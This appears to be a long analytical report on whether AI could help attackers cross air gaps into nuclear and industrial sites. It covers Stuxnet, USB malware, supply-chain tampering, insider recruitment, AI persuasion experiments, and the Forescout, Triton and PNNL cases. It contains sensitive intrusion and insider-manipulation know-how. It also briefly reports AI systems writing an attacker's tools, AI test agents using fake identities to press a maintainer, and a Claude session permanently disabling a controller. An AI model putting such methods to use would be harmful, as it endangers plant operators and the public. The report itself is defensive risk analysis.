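Langner argued that the attackers must have rehearsed on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. He inferred this from the complexity of the code. The *New York Times* had reported in 2011, again from unnamed sources, that Israel tested the program on similar centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site. If those sources are right, the attackers built a replica of part of the secret plant to prepare the attack.

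All this effort delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps two years, by Langner's estimate. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. No outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner conceded that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had a different cause.

Langner believed that the attackers chose to limit the damage so as to wear the machines out and make Iran's engineers doubt themselves. The code partly supports this, because the 2009 version left the protection system working even though the attackers already had the means to disable it. Destroying every running centrifuge would also have revealed the attack, and Iran could have replaced them.

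The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, concluded that such weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Lindsay argued that the difficulty of building them makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people assume. Langner was much more worried, and wrote that attackers could reuse Stuxnet's methods without a state's resources. But Langner had in mind power stations and chemical plants, which use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. Langner agreed that the intelligence, infiltration and testing for Natanz had required a state. The two therefore have little to disagree about when a target is both isolated and bespoke.

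Later work suggests the effort was even larger. The Hertie School's summary of a talk by Lindsay describes Stuxnet as one part of a series of discreet campaigns that lasted two decades.

### Seventeen toolsets, and what they were for

ESET's 2021 review counted 17 toolkits built to attack air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, and all attacked Windows computers. ESET attributed every toolkit to the kind of skilled, persistent group that usually works for a state. About half of the toolkits could only bring information out, so the attackers could not send new commands or fix mistakes.

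All of them did some kind of spying. Even Stuxnet collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected, according to SecurityWeek's account of the review. ESET's summary mentions sabotage in "at least one case". The difference between spying and sabotage matters for cascade scenarios because a saboteur has to make a particular machine do a particular thing, while a spy can take whatever files turn up, whenever the drive comes back.

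The true number of toolsets is surely higher than 17. Security companies learn about new malware (hostile software) largely from reports that their products send back, and an isolated computer sends none. USBStealer, for example, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. The record might undercount spying most, because spying is easier to hide than sabotage. But sabotage can also go unnoticed, since Stuxnet's victims could mistake its effects for ordinary breakdowns.

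The cases reported since then are similar. GoldenJackal built a second toolset and used it against a government organisation in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024. ESET thought two such toolsets in five years unusual for one group, and never found out how the attackers first got in. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. Its tools hide the files on a USB drive behind lookalike shortcuts, then use the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. The final payload can record keystrokes, sound and video. Park names no victim, so the report shows that the group built the means to cross an air gap, but not that it crossed one.

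### The Japanese army's USB drives

A case from Japan suggests that crossing the gap can take very little skill. In February 2025, somebody at an army headquarters near Osaka noticed a computer running slowly. The army tested eight USB drives and found the same malware on six. Staff had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers over nearly a year, and almost half of them handled classified data such as troop movements (Cluley, 2026, *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*).

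Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network and uses portable drives to bring in outside data. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) reports that army rules required staff to scan drives on receipt and during use, but they did not scan the infected ones. 三村's *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (2026) reports that the army concluded one of its members had brought in the malware on a drive from outside the normal purchasing system. The army could not establish where the drive came from. Nakanishi's *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (2026) reports that in July the government announced a survey of how local authorities use portable drives.

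Investigators matched the malware to a strain that an American company had linked to a Chinese hacking group. But the defence ministry says it was an old type that only copied itself and didn't steal data or contact anyone. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the code got into a classified military network and did nothing there but copy itself, because nobody had written a payload for that network.

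### Code that arrives inside a trusted product

An attacker can also tamper with a product before the owner receives it. The owner's staff then bring the code inside themselves, believing it is a patch or a spare part. Langner notes that saboteurs had supplied Iran with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment before anyone tried software. *Russian organizations targeted by backdoor masquerading as secure networking software updates* (Demidov, Kucherin and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes a digital version of this tactic.

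Even a USB drive designed to be secure can carry malicious code across a physical gap. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed for moving files between machines in sensitive environments. Attackers hid code in the drive's access software, which then stole files from the protected area and spread to other drives of the same type.

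This method reaches many sites at once but gives the attacker little control over which ones. Counterfeit drives carrying the malware from the Japanese case were on sale through large online shops at 30 to 50% below the real brands' prices, and infections turned up in factories and research centres across several industries. If somebody meant those drives for the army, they couldn't control who else bought them.

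On connected networks, attackers can choose their targets after infecting them. In 2020 intruders slipped code into an update of SolarWinds' network management software. The company said that up to 18,000 customers had installed it, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to compromise. The intruders could choose because the infected computers contacted them. Code behind an air gap can't contact its makers, so it has to identify the right target by itself. Stuxnet did so by comparing each controller's configuration with the one at Natanz, which was possible only because its makers already knew that configuration. Simpler checks may not work behind an air gap. *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, by Mühr and Chung, describes a USB worm, which IBM found in 2025, that runs only on devices with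 internet addresses in Thailand. A computer that has never been online has no such address to check.

Each extra site also increases the chance of discovery. A small antivirus company in Belarus came across Stuxnet in 2010. A plant that has run the same software for ten years may not install the tampered update.

### Signals by radio, heat and sound

University researchers regularly announce new ways to get data out of an isolated computer by making its parts give off sound, heat, light or radio waves that a receiver can pick up. News reports often describe these as ways to defeat an air gap. TrojPix, which came out of Shandong University in 2026, changes the pixels on a screen so that the video cable gives off faint radio signals. *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (SC Media, 2026) gives its top speed as 8.1 megabits per second, enough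 to send a gigabyte in under 20 minutes. It can run while the display appears to be off. In October 2026 another team demonstrated SPECTER, which leaks data through a computer's control of USB power, for example by changing how a phone charges (Ahmed, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, 2026).

Both techniques carry data out of a computer that already has malware on it, but neither helps an attacker get the malware in. TrojPix also needs a receiver nearby, so the attacker has to get a device or a person close to a building that probably has guards.

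Such a channel could shorten the wait for results. A spy would not need the USB drive to come back, and a saboteur might find out whether the code had worked. Attackers do not seem to have needed one. ESET found no confirmed use of these signals in any publicly disclosed attack up to 2021, and advised owners to deal with USB drives first. People have claimed sightings, but no published analysis supports them.

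### What skill at finding flaws adds

Once the drive is plugged in, an attacker has to get code running on the isolated computer, and ESET found three ways of doing this. The code can exploit a flaw and start by itself, the attacker can trick an honest user into opening it, or an accomplice can run it on purpose. Only the first requires an unknown flaw. More than three-quarters of the 17 toolsets relied on malicious Windows shortcuts or on files that start automatically. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over a decade, and an AI that finds such flaws easily could keep replacing the ones Microsoft fixes.

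Once code has crossed the gap, skill at finding flaws may hardly matter. Stuxnet used the controllers' normal features, not unknown flaws in them. Those features let anyone who could reach a controller change its program. Langner considers such features more useful to an attacker than bugs, because the manufacturer won't remove them with a quick patch.

Stuxnet's Windows zero-days did help with delivery, though. They let the 2009 version travel with people who had no idea they were carrying it, so the attackers no longer had to infect the right engineer's computer directly. This is the best argument that skill at finding flaws helps get code across a physical gap. Someone still has to bring a drive into the building, but many more drives become useful to the attackers if they happen to go there. The zero-days also made the 2009 version so odd that antivirus researchers took a closer look,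 whereas the first version had looked like an ordinary project file and gone unrecognised for years.

People who expect AI to overcome air gaps can reply that it makes the rest of the work cheaper too. For several parts of the job this is right:

- **Writing the tools.** Claude did most of this for the attacker in Monterrey, so a group like GoldenJackal might now replace a whole toolset whenever somebody exposed the last one.
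- **Breaking into the contractor.** A contractor's office is an ordinary connected network, the kind that agents in Booz Allen's tests took over from outside.
- **Adapting exploits.** Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that used generative AI to improve a published exploit for a website plug-in, so that it could scan for victims on a large scale.
- **Intelligence.** A model can read a contractor's stolen files far faster than a team of analysts, and pick out which engineer visits the plant and what equipment is there.

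The last of these still depends on somebody having written the information down on a computer that the attacker can reach.

AI might also reduce the need for outside guidance. An attacker could in principle put a downloadable model on the drive, and it could explore the isolated network and correct its own mistakes without waiting weeks for instructions. None of the campaigns described here did this. The model would have to run on a machine inside the network, and an old engineering workstation probably lacks the memory and processing power. A program that size would also be hard to hide on such a machine.

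A better model hardly changes the attacker's other requirements. Building a test cascade still takes centrifuges and uranium gas. The attacker also still has to wait for the technician's next visit, which may be months away, unless they can persuade someone inside to plug in a drive sooner.

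## Manipulating or recruiting people inside

An attacker who cannot reach a computer over a network needs somebody who can walk up to it. An insider is a person with legitimate access who helps an attacker, knowingly or not. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which collects cases from many kinds of guarded sites, reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. That is good evidence that guarded sites are hard to rob without inside help. It doesn't show how hard that help is to get, because nobody has a count of the failed attempts.

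### Five kinds of insider

| Insider | Why they help | What they could do at an isolated site | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | They think the task is legitimate | Carry in a tampered file, drive or spare part during ordinary work | The task has to look normal to them and to their colleagues |
| Careless | They break a rule to save time | Skip a scan, or leave a modem connected | The attacker cannot choose the moment or the machine |
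| Paid | They want the money | Run code on purpose, or describe how the plant works | They may report the offer, or take the money and do nothing |
| Coerced | They fear harm to themselves or their families | The same, and perhaps break a rule they would never break for money | Violent threats need people near the victim, who may go to the police |
| Convinced | They believe in the cause | The same, possibly for years | Such people are rare, and the attacker has to find them |

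What an insider can do also depends on their job. A cleaner may be able to touch a computer but have no account on it, whereas a control engineer loads new programs as part of their work.

Skill at finding software flaws can reduce what an insider has to do, though it isn't a means of recruiting one. For example, contractors probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz without knowing it.

People's motives do not always fit one row of the table. Bunn and Sagan describe Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to its poor security and earn a reward. Rodney Wilkinson, a clear example of a convinced insider, worked with the African National Congress and needed no computer to set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg plant in 1982, before the plant had started operating. John Deutch carelessly handled highly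 sensitive secrets on a computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI systems now persuade strangers better than skilled people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a neutral topic.

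In the first experiment, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. Even after the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, it beat them by about 4 points.

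The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. Recruitment depends on whether a person agrees to help, so the share of people who gave anything is a closer measure than the amount they gave. The gap in that share was smaller, with Claude persuading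 only about 6 more people in every 100 to give than the canvassers did.

These conversations were short, and both sides knew they were having them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to slow, hidden influence. The researchers built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters several weeks to get used to it, then randomly split them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

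The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero on that question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The gap is partly because 40% of the covert group never received the message, as the subject did not come up. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest, so a passing remark is probably also a weak argument.

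Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The open conversation was far more obviously an attempt to persuade. It still worked on a policy question, but an employee whose job includes reporting suspicious approaches might react differently to such an obvious one.

There is other evidence that AI persuades well once a conversation is under way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. A general superintelligence might be even more persuasive, but its persuasiveness would be a separate ability from finding software flaws.

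### From a £1 donation to a crime

Giving a pound to a children's charity is legal, and most people approve of it. The donors in the experiment had only just received the money as a bonus, and they could give it away within minutes of the conversation. An employee who brings hostile code into a guarded site betrays colleagues and risks prison and the loss of a career. The employee must also act after having days or weeks to reconsider, in a building where the persuader can't follow.

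The effects faded over several months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donors again about four and a half months later, with a new £1 bonus, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up, usually ten months later. A recruiter could keep talking to the employee in the meantime, but the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

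The source of the AI's advantage may not carry over to persuading insiders either. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable factual claims each, and the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views. Supplying many facts suits a debate about public policy, but an employee who refuses a bribe usually has reasons other than a lack of information.

The experiments may also understate the danger. They report average effects, but an attacker needs only one person, who may be easier to persuade than average. A charity that persuades most people slightly could get the same average score as an extremist group that completely persuades one person in ten thousand. The AI in the experiments was also prompted to argue openly from information, whereas a criminal recruiter could use flattery or exploit loneliness or fear.

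An attacker can deceive people inside without changing what they are willing to do. In the policy experiments, people could hardly tell when their partner was telling them falsehoods. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had lied was only 0.05. This is more worrying for an isolated site than the donation result, because a technician who believes that a file came from the usual supplier will carry it in without breaking any rule or agreeing to commit a crime.

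### People whom attackers have approached

In the summer of 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, flew to the United States to recruit an employee of a company in Nevada. He met the employee many times, supplied a disposable phone and promised $1 million for putting malware on the company's network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The plan was to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The employee told the company, which called the FBI. Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*). The department did not name the company, but Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, identified it as Tesla, and Elon Musk confirmed this, according to SecurityWeek.

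The case shows that a very large bribe and weeks of personal contact can fail, and that reporting the offer can end an attack before it starts. We can't infer from one refusal how often people refuse. Employees who accept a bribe and are never caught do not appear in press releases, nor do those who refuse one and tell nobody.

Unlike Kriuchkov, an AI recruiter could approach many people at once and could not be arrested. But it would have to win trust without meeting anyone, and an employee to whom a stranger offers money by text may well suspect a fraud or a test by the security department.

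The thieves who took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used deception instead. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) describes five months of preparation. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's role and colleagues.

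In September, somebody posing as a project director at an invented company wrote to a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. The attackers then used the engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take over the machines of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

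The request looked to the second engineer like a normal part of applying for a job, so it could succeed without the engineer agreeing to help rob Binance. At Tesla, an offer of $1 million had failed. The approach also suited its target, since engineers looking for jobs expect strangers to contact them. An AI could prepare many such approaches, although neither Constantin nor Binance's account in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes AI conducting the interviews.

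The deception gave the attackers so much because everything was connected. They controlled the engineer's computer remotely, moved from it to other machines, and emptied online wallets. If the same engineer had worked on an isolated control system, the malware would have infected a computer outside the air gap. The attackers would still have needed the engineer to carry something in, and a job applicant has no obvious reason to take a coding test into a control room.

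Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Attackers who can keep trying after dozens of failures don't need a method that works on most people.

People can also work for an attacker for months without suspecting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian influence campaign that ran the Social Research Center, a bogus research organisation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators controlled the centre through an invented person and hired local staff, who appear to have done real research in good faith. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora, but its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation.

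An AI could play the part of the invented employer. But the Latin American staff had no access to secrets, and their work was harmless in itself. An attacker could use a front like this to gather public information about a site or to pay a specialist for advice. Using one to get a vetted employee to act inside the site would be much harder, because that person already has an employer who decides what enters the site.

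Other attackers try to get hired themselves instead of recruiting an employee. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used the company's models for what looked like several deceptive attempts to get hired as IT workers. This works best for remote jobs. A job at an isolated site requires a real person who can pass the checks and work on site every day.

AI agents can use online markets to hire people for errands they cannot do themselves, such as delivering a parcel, taking a photograph or meeting someone. But the people hired are outsiders, so a guard will stop them at the gate. Their main use to an attacker would be to meet an employee in person, as Kriuchkov did, on behalf of a distant AI. The hired person would also be a witness who might go to the police.

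In July 2026, test agents at AISI used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

### Safeguards, and how they fail

Sites with something to protect do not rely on every employee being honest and alert. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) already recommended regular training, logging staff computer activity, and separating duties so that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. Four safeguards matter most for an isolated site.

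**Vetting** means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access, and sometimes again later. It works best against people who were already a risk when they applied. Bunn and Sagan point out that many insiders turned to crime only after years in the job, like Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. No background check can show how a loyal person will act if someone threatens their family.

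**Two-person rules** require a second authorised person to be present for a critical action. In 2004, two managers had to work together to open the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast, so thieves took both their families hostage and left with £26 million. Insiders worked together in roughly 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold bomb-grade material, no expert rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

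Such a rule is weaker still against deception. The second person can see a colleague installing the scheduled update, but can't see what is in it. An attacker can use the same story to convince both people that the update is genuine, which is hardly more difficult than convincing one.

**Media checks** control the drives and laptops that people bring in. Scanning software recognises known malware better than new code, so an AI that writes a fresh tool for each target has a fair chance of getting past it. A rule that only the site's own drives may enter can keep out code that a scanner would miss, but only if people obey it. Staff in the Japanese army did not always scan their drives as the rules required.

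**Reporting duties** require staff to tell the security office about strange approaches and about colleagues who worry them. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and told fellow union members to look out "if a holy war comes". None of them seems to have reported it. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97% had already worried a supervisor or colleague, but their organisations ignored the signs.

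The 97% figure makes prevention look easier than it is, because it covers only saboteurs. If 5% (an invented figure) of the staff at a site of 1,000 did something that worried a colleague, the security office would have 50 people to look into, and most likely none of them would be planning anything. Colleagues know that most people who worry them are not planning anything, and that a report can get someone fired.

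Grievances are a more useful sign. In the same study, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. An AI that had stolen a company's email could search it for such people, but managers can find them too. Bunn and Sagan write that dealing with complaints fairly is neither difficult nor expensive.

Staff also learn where the safeguards are weak. At one Russian nuclear institute, a sensitive American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one guarded the corridor to a vault. Every Thursday, fumes from the building next door set off the American detector, so staff switched it off on those days. Anyone who worked there knew this and could have told an outside attacker.

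Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often safeguards fail. They say that nuclear power plants do not routinely break their security rules. They advise using several layers of safeguards and not assuming that any single layer will hold.

### Fifty people with access

A simple calculation shows how much depends on one number that nobody has measured. In this hypothetical example, an attacker approaches all 50 people who have access to a site. The percentages that follow are invented.

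Suppose an attacker approaches 50 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help and a 1% chance of reporting the approach. The attacker has about a 5% chance of getting at least one helper (1 − 0.999^50), and the chance that nobody reports the approach is about 60% (0.99^50). If each person's chance of agreeing is 5% instead, the attacker's chance of getting a helper rises to about 92%, while the chance that nobody reports the approach stays at about 60%.

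A careful attacker would go to one person at a time and stop at the first yes. If a single report ends the attempt, the results are:

| Chance that each person agrees | Chance that each person reports | At least one of the 50 would agree | Somebody agrees before anybody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 5% | 1% | 92% | 80% |
| 5% | 20% | 92% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

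Reporting can therefore make up for much weakness elsewhere. When many people have access, the last column approaches the chance of agreeing divided by the sum of the chances of agreeing and reporting. If people are then four times as likely to report as to agree, about four attempts in five fail. But this holds only if the first report ends the attempt. An AI using false identities could come back under another name or move on to a similar site.

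The calculation unrealistically assumes that each person decides independently, although colleagues share managers, pay disputes and training. The average chance of agreeing would still be 0.1% if morale had collapsed at one site in fifty, giving everybody there a 5% chance, and nobody at the other 49 would agree. An attacker who picked a site at random would then succeed only about 2% of the time, while one who could identify the unhappy site would succeed 92% of the time. Being able to identify it would not help an attacker who needs one particular site. Links between colleagues can also help the defenders, because one report usually leads managers to warn everybody else.

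The attacker may also need particular people. If only three of the 50 can load a control program, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, the attacker has a 14% chance of getting the help of at least one. If the job takes two specific people, the chance that both agree is about 1 in 400, or higher if the same threat or lie works on both.

The result depends most on how likely each person is to agree. As that probability rises from 0.1% to 5%, recruitment goes from unlikely to nearly certain, and the evidence does not settle where in that range, or outside it, a real site would fall. The donation experiment measured a different act by different people. A realistic test would require trying to corrupt vetted employees without telling them it was an experiment, which few organisations would allow.

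The figure must also vary with the request. It is probably tiny for knowingly sabotaging a reactor, but it could easily be above 5% for plugging in a drive that seems to come from the usual supplier, and a person who has been deceived doesn't know there is anything to report. To guard against AI persuasion, a site should therefore worry first about ordinary-looking requests and use safeguards that still work when an honest employee is fooled, such as refusing every drive from outside and testing each update on a separate machine first.

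## Testing an attack without a copy of the target

An attacker who tricks a technician into carrying a file into an isolated site may get only one attempt. The code in that file then has to work the first time it runs, on equipment the attacker may never have handled. An attacker with a copy of the equipment can test the code repeatedly and fix its mistakes beforehand.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack depends on eight independent guesses about the target, each with an 80% chance of being right. With a copy, the attacker can test the guesses one by one and correct the wrong ones. Without a copy, all eight have to be right at once, and the chance of that is about 17%. A more capable AI would guess better. If each guess had a 98% chance of being right, the attack would work about 85% of the time, but the attacker would not know beforehand whether a given attempt would fail.

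An attacker can use a single controller on a laboratory bench to test whether the code runs on the target computer. But testing whether the machinery then does what the attacker wants requires the plant or a good imitation of it.

### Breaking in, then building the attack

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides serious attacks on industrial systems into two stages. In the first, which resembles ordinary espionage, the attackers research the target, break in, set up a way to send commands, and steal information about the plant. In the second, they use that information to develop an attack for that particular plant and test it on similar or identical equipment before delivering it.

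A long time may pass between the stages, and the owner is unlikely to notice the development work because it happens elsewhere. Assante and Lee think only "brazen" attackers, with a very low opinion of the plant's staff, would experiment on the live system. They suggest that governments watch for unusual purchases of industrial equipment, which may mean somebody is preparing the second stage.

Of the two case studies, only Stuxnet is known to have completed both stages. Havex, a spying program, collected information from thousands of sites over at least three years, but nobody has documented a second stage. Two cases can't show how often attackers skip the testing, and the model allows for shortcuts, such as skipping most of the first stage when the attacker finds a controller on the open internet.

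Skill at finding flaws helps an attacker break in and write the code for the second stage, but it doesn't give them anything to test that code on.

### Knowing which valve does the damage

The attacker also has to know which valve to open, when to open it, and how the safety systems will respond. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi named this knowledge "process comprehension" in their 2017 paper *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They used a small test plant with two water tanks to work out what an attacker would need to learn to flood one tank without the operators noticing.

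The controller's program was the obvious place to start, but no single device held a full description of the system. A copy of the program from an engineer's laptop included labels such as "Valve 2", while a copy from the controller could contain only memory addresses. The piping diagram showed mechanical parts that the program left out, including valves that stop water from flowing backwards. A second sensor reported to a remote control room by a separate route, so falsifying the local operator's screen would not have been enough.

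An attacker also cannot hide a flood by deleting a log file. Green and colleagues mention that attackers in Ukraine blocked the telephone lines customers would have used to report the disruption.

The researchers had full access to their own plant, so their work is better evidence of how much an attacker must know than of how hard that knowledge is to get. They note that many of the useful documents are stored on ordinary office computers. An AI agent that has taken over a company's network could probably find and combine them in hours. But the owner of a secret one-off system may keep such documents on isolated computers too.

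### A WAGO controller on the bench

In September 2026, Forescout reported an experiment with two related controllers from the manufacturer WAGO. The researchers gave Claude a working exploit for the first controller, the firmware of the second, and the second controller running on a bench. The flaw was already public. Claude had no source code and no tool for looking inside the controller while it ran.

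Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the controller, but taking control of it was much harder. In one session, it misread the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work. Other sessions reached the limit on how much text the model could handle before it found the problem. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a higher limit, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and pointed it to the relevant part of the firmware. They also supplied missing details about the code and steered Claude away from dead ends.

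The breakthrough depended on having the device. Claude measured how long the controller kept running after each attempt, and it always crashed at the same point, whatever code Claude had sent. This suggested that the controller was overwriting the code before it could run. Claude confirmed this in the firmware and found a way around it. Once its code ran, Claude needed only 12 minutes to produce two working payloads, each of which made the controller send a harmless network message.

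This last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Claude then tried to extend the payloads into a tool for controlling the device remotely. One of its tests wrote to the controller's permanent memory and disabled the device for good.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and would still have had a working controller at the end. Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed help with "what to exploit and how". That finding may already be out of date. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, so a current model would probably need much less help.

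An attacker with only one attempt at a remote site would have had to send the first version of the exploit, which failed. Nobody would have timed the crashes, so Claude would have lacked the clue that led to the solution. The site's engineers might have had a crashed controller to investigate. A stronger model might have found the problem by reading the firmware, but it could not have confirmed the answer before sending the exploit. Even the successful version showed only that the controller would send a message, since no pump or motor was attached to it.

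### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders at a Saudi plant made a mistake that exposed them, despite careful preparation. Their malware, Triton, attacked the plant's safety instrumented system, a set of separate controllers that stop a process when it becomes dangerous. Disabling these controllers removes a protection against accidents but does not itself cause one.

E&E News identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea, and based its account on interviews and unpublished documents. The intruders got into the office network through a badly configured firewall and moved on to the plant's systems. In June, a safety controller shut down part of the complex for no apparent reason. Engineers from its maker, Schneider Electric, found nothing very unusual when they examined it on site and in their laboratory, and the plant restarted.

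On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped. This time investigators found Triton, which had compromised at least six controllers. The plant stayed shut for more than a week.

The intruders apparently did not mean to stop the plant's process. The safety controllers shut it down when a check on their code failed, according to the *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that Schneider blamed a bug in Triton.

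The shutdown exposed the intruders, but accounts differ on what they wanted. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Tried to Cause Saudi Petrochemical Plant Blast* cites a *New York Times* report that they were trying to cause a deadly explosion. Sources who spoke to E&E News thought the intruders wanted to keep their access and wait for the right moment.

The attackers behind Triton had prepared extensively. Triton matched the exact model and firmware version of the plant's controller and used a zero-day in it. The security company FireEye, which investigated the intrusion, concluded that the attackers had built and tested the tool beforehand, according to Security Affairs. Purdue cyberTAP writes that they had been inside the plant's systems since 2014, but that date is uncertain. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) gives that date for tests of the group's hacking tools and does not say when the group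 entered the plant. FireEye linked the group to a Russian government research institute but had no proof that the institute wrote Triton.

The case is good evidence that rehearsing on the right equipment does not guarantee success at a particular plant, but much weaker evidence that attackers get only one chance. If the intruders also caused the June shutdown, they made a serious mistake and still kept their access for two more months. FireEye describes them struggling to run a tool on victims' computers, testing a customised version elsewhere, and trying again the next day. They could do this because they had a connection. If they had sent Triton across an air gap on a USB drive, they might never have learned that anything had gone wrong.

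### Substitutes for a copy

An attacker without a copy can practise on something else. Every substitute requires some knowledge of the target, and leaves something untested.

| Substitute | What the attacker has to know about the target | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated plant | Its layout, flow rates, control program and settings | Whatever the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
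| Emulated controller, meaning its firmware running on an ordinary computer | The exact model and version, with a copy of the firmware | Precise timing, and the attached machinery |
| Second-hand equipment | The exact models and versions | The owner's program and settings, and the physical process |
| A less important victim | Which other sites use the same equipment for a similar process | Every difference between the two sites |
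| A model of the plant that an AI works out for itself | Live readings, or documents good enough to replace them | Whether the model is right, if the AI cannot check it against the plant |

AI already speeds up work on simulators. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's simulation of a water plant, a system built on Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. The attack had more than 100 steps, and the system generates its own fix when it hits an error (PNNL, 2026). However, Anthropic acknowledged that an AI company would not have had such a realistic test environment. An AI could quickly write the software for a new simulator, but it would still need someone's measurements of the real plant.

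Second-hand equipment can be easy to get. Wccftech, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that components of the safety system at the Saudi plant sold for about $40,000 on eBay. Nozomi Networks, a security company, argued that creating the Triton malware did not require a state's resources, though it says the difficulty of carrying out an attack depends on the site's defences and equipment. FireEye thought that only a small share of attackers could have developed the malware. Anyone who bought the controllers would still have had no refinery to connect them to, and a one-off military system is unlikely to be sold second-hand.

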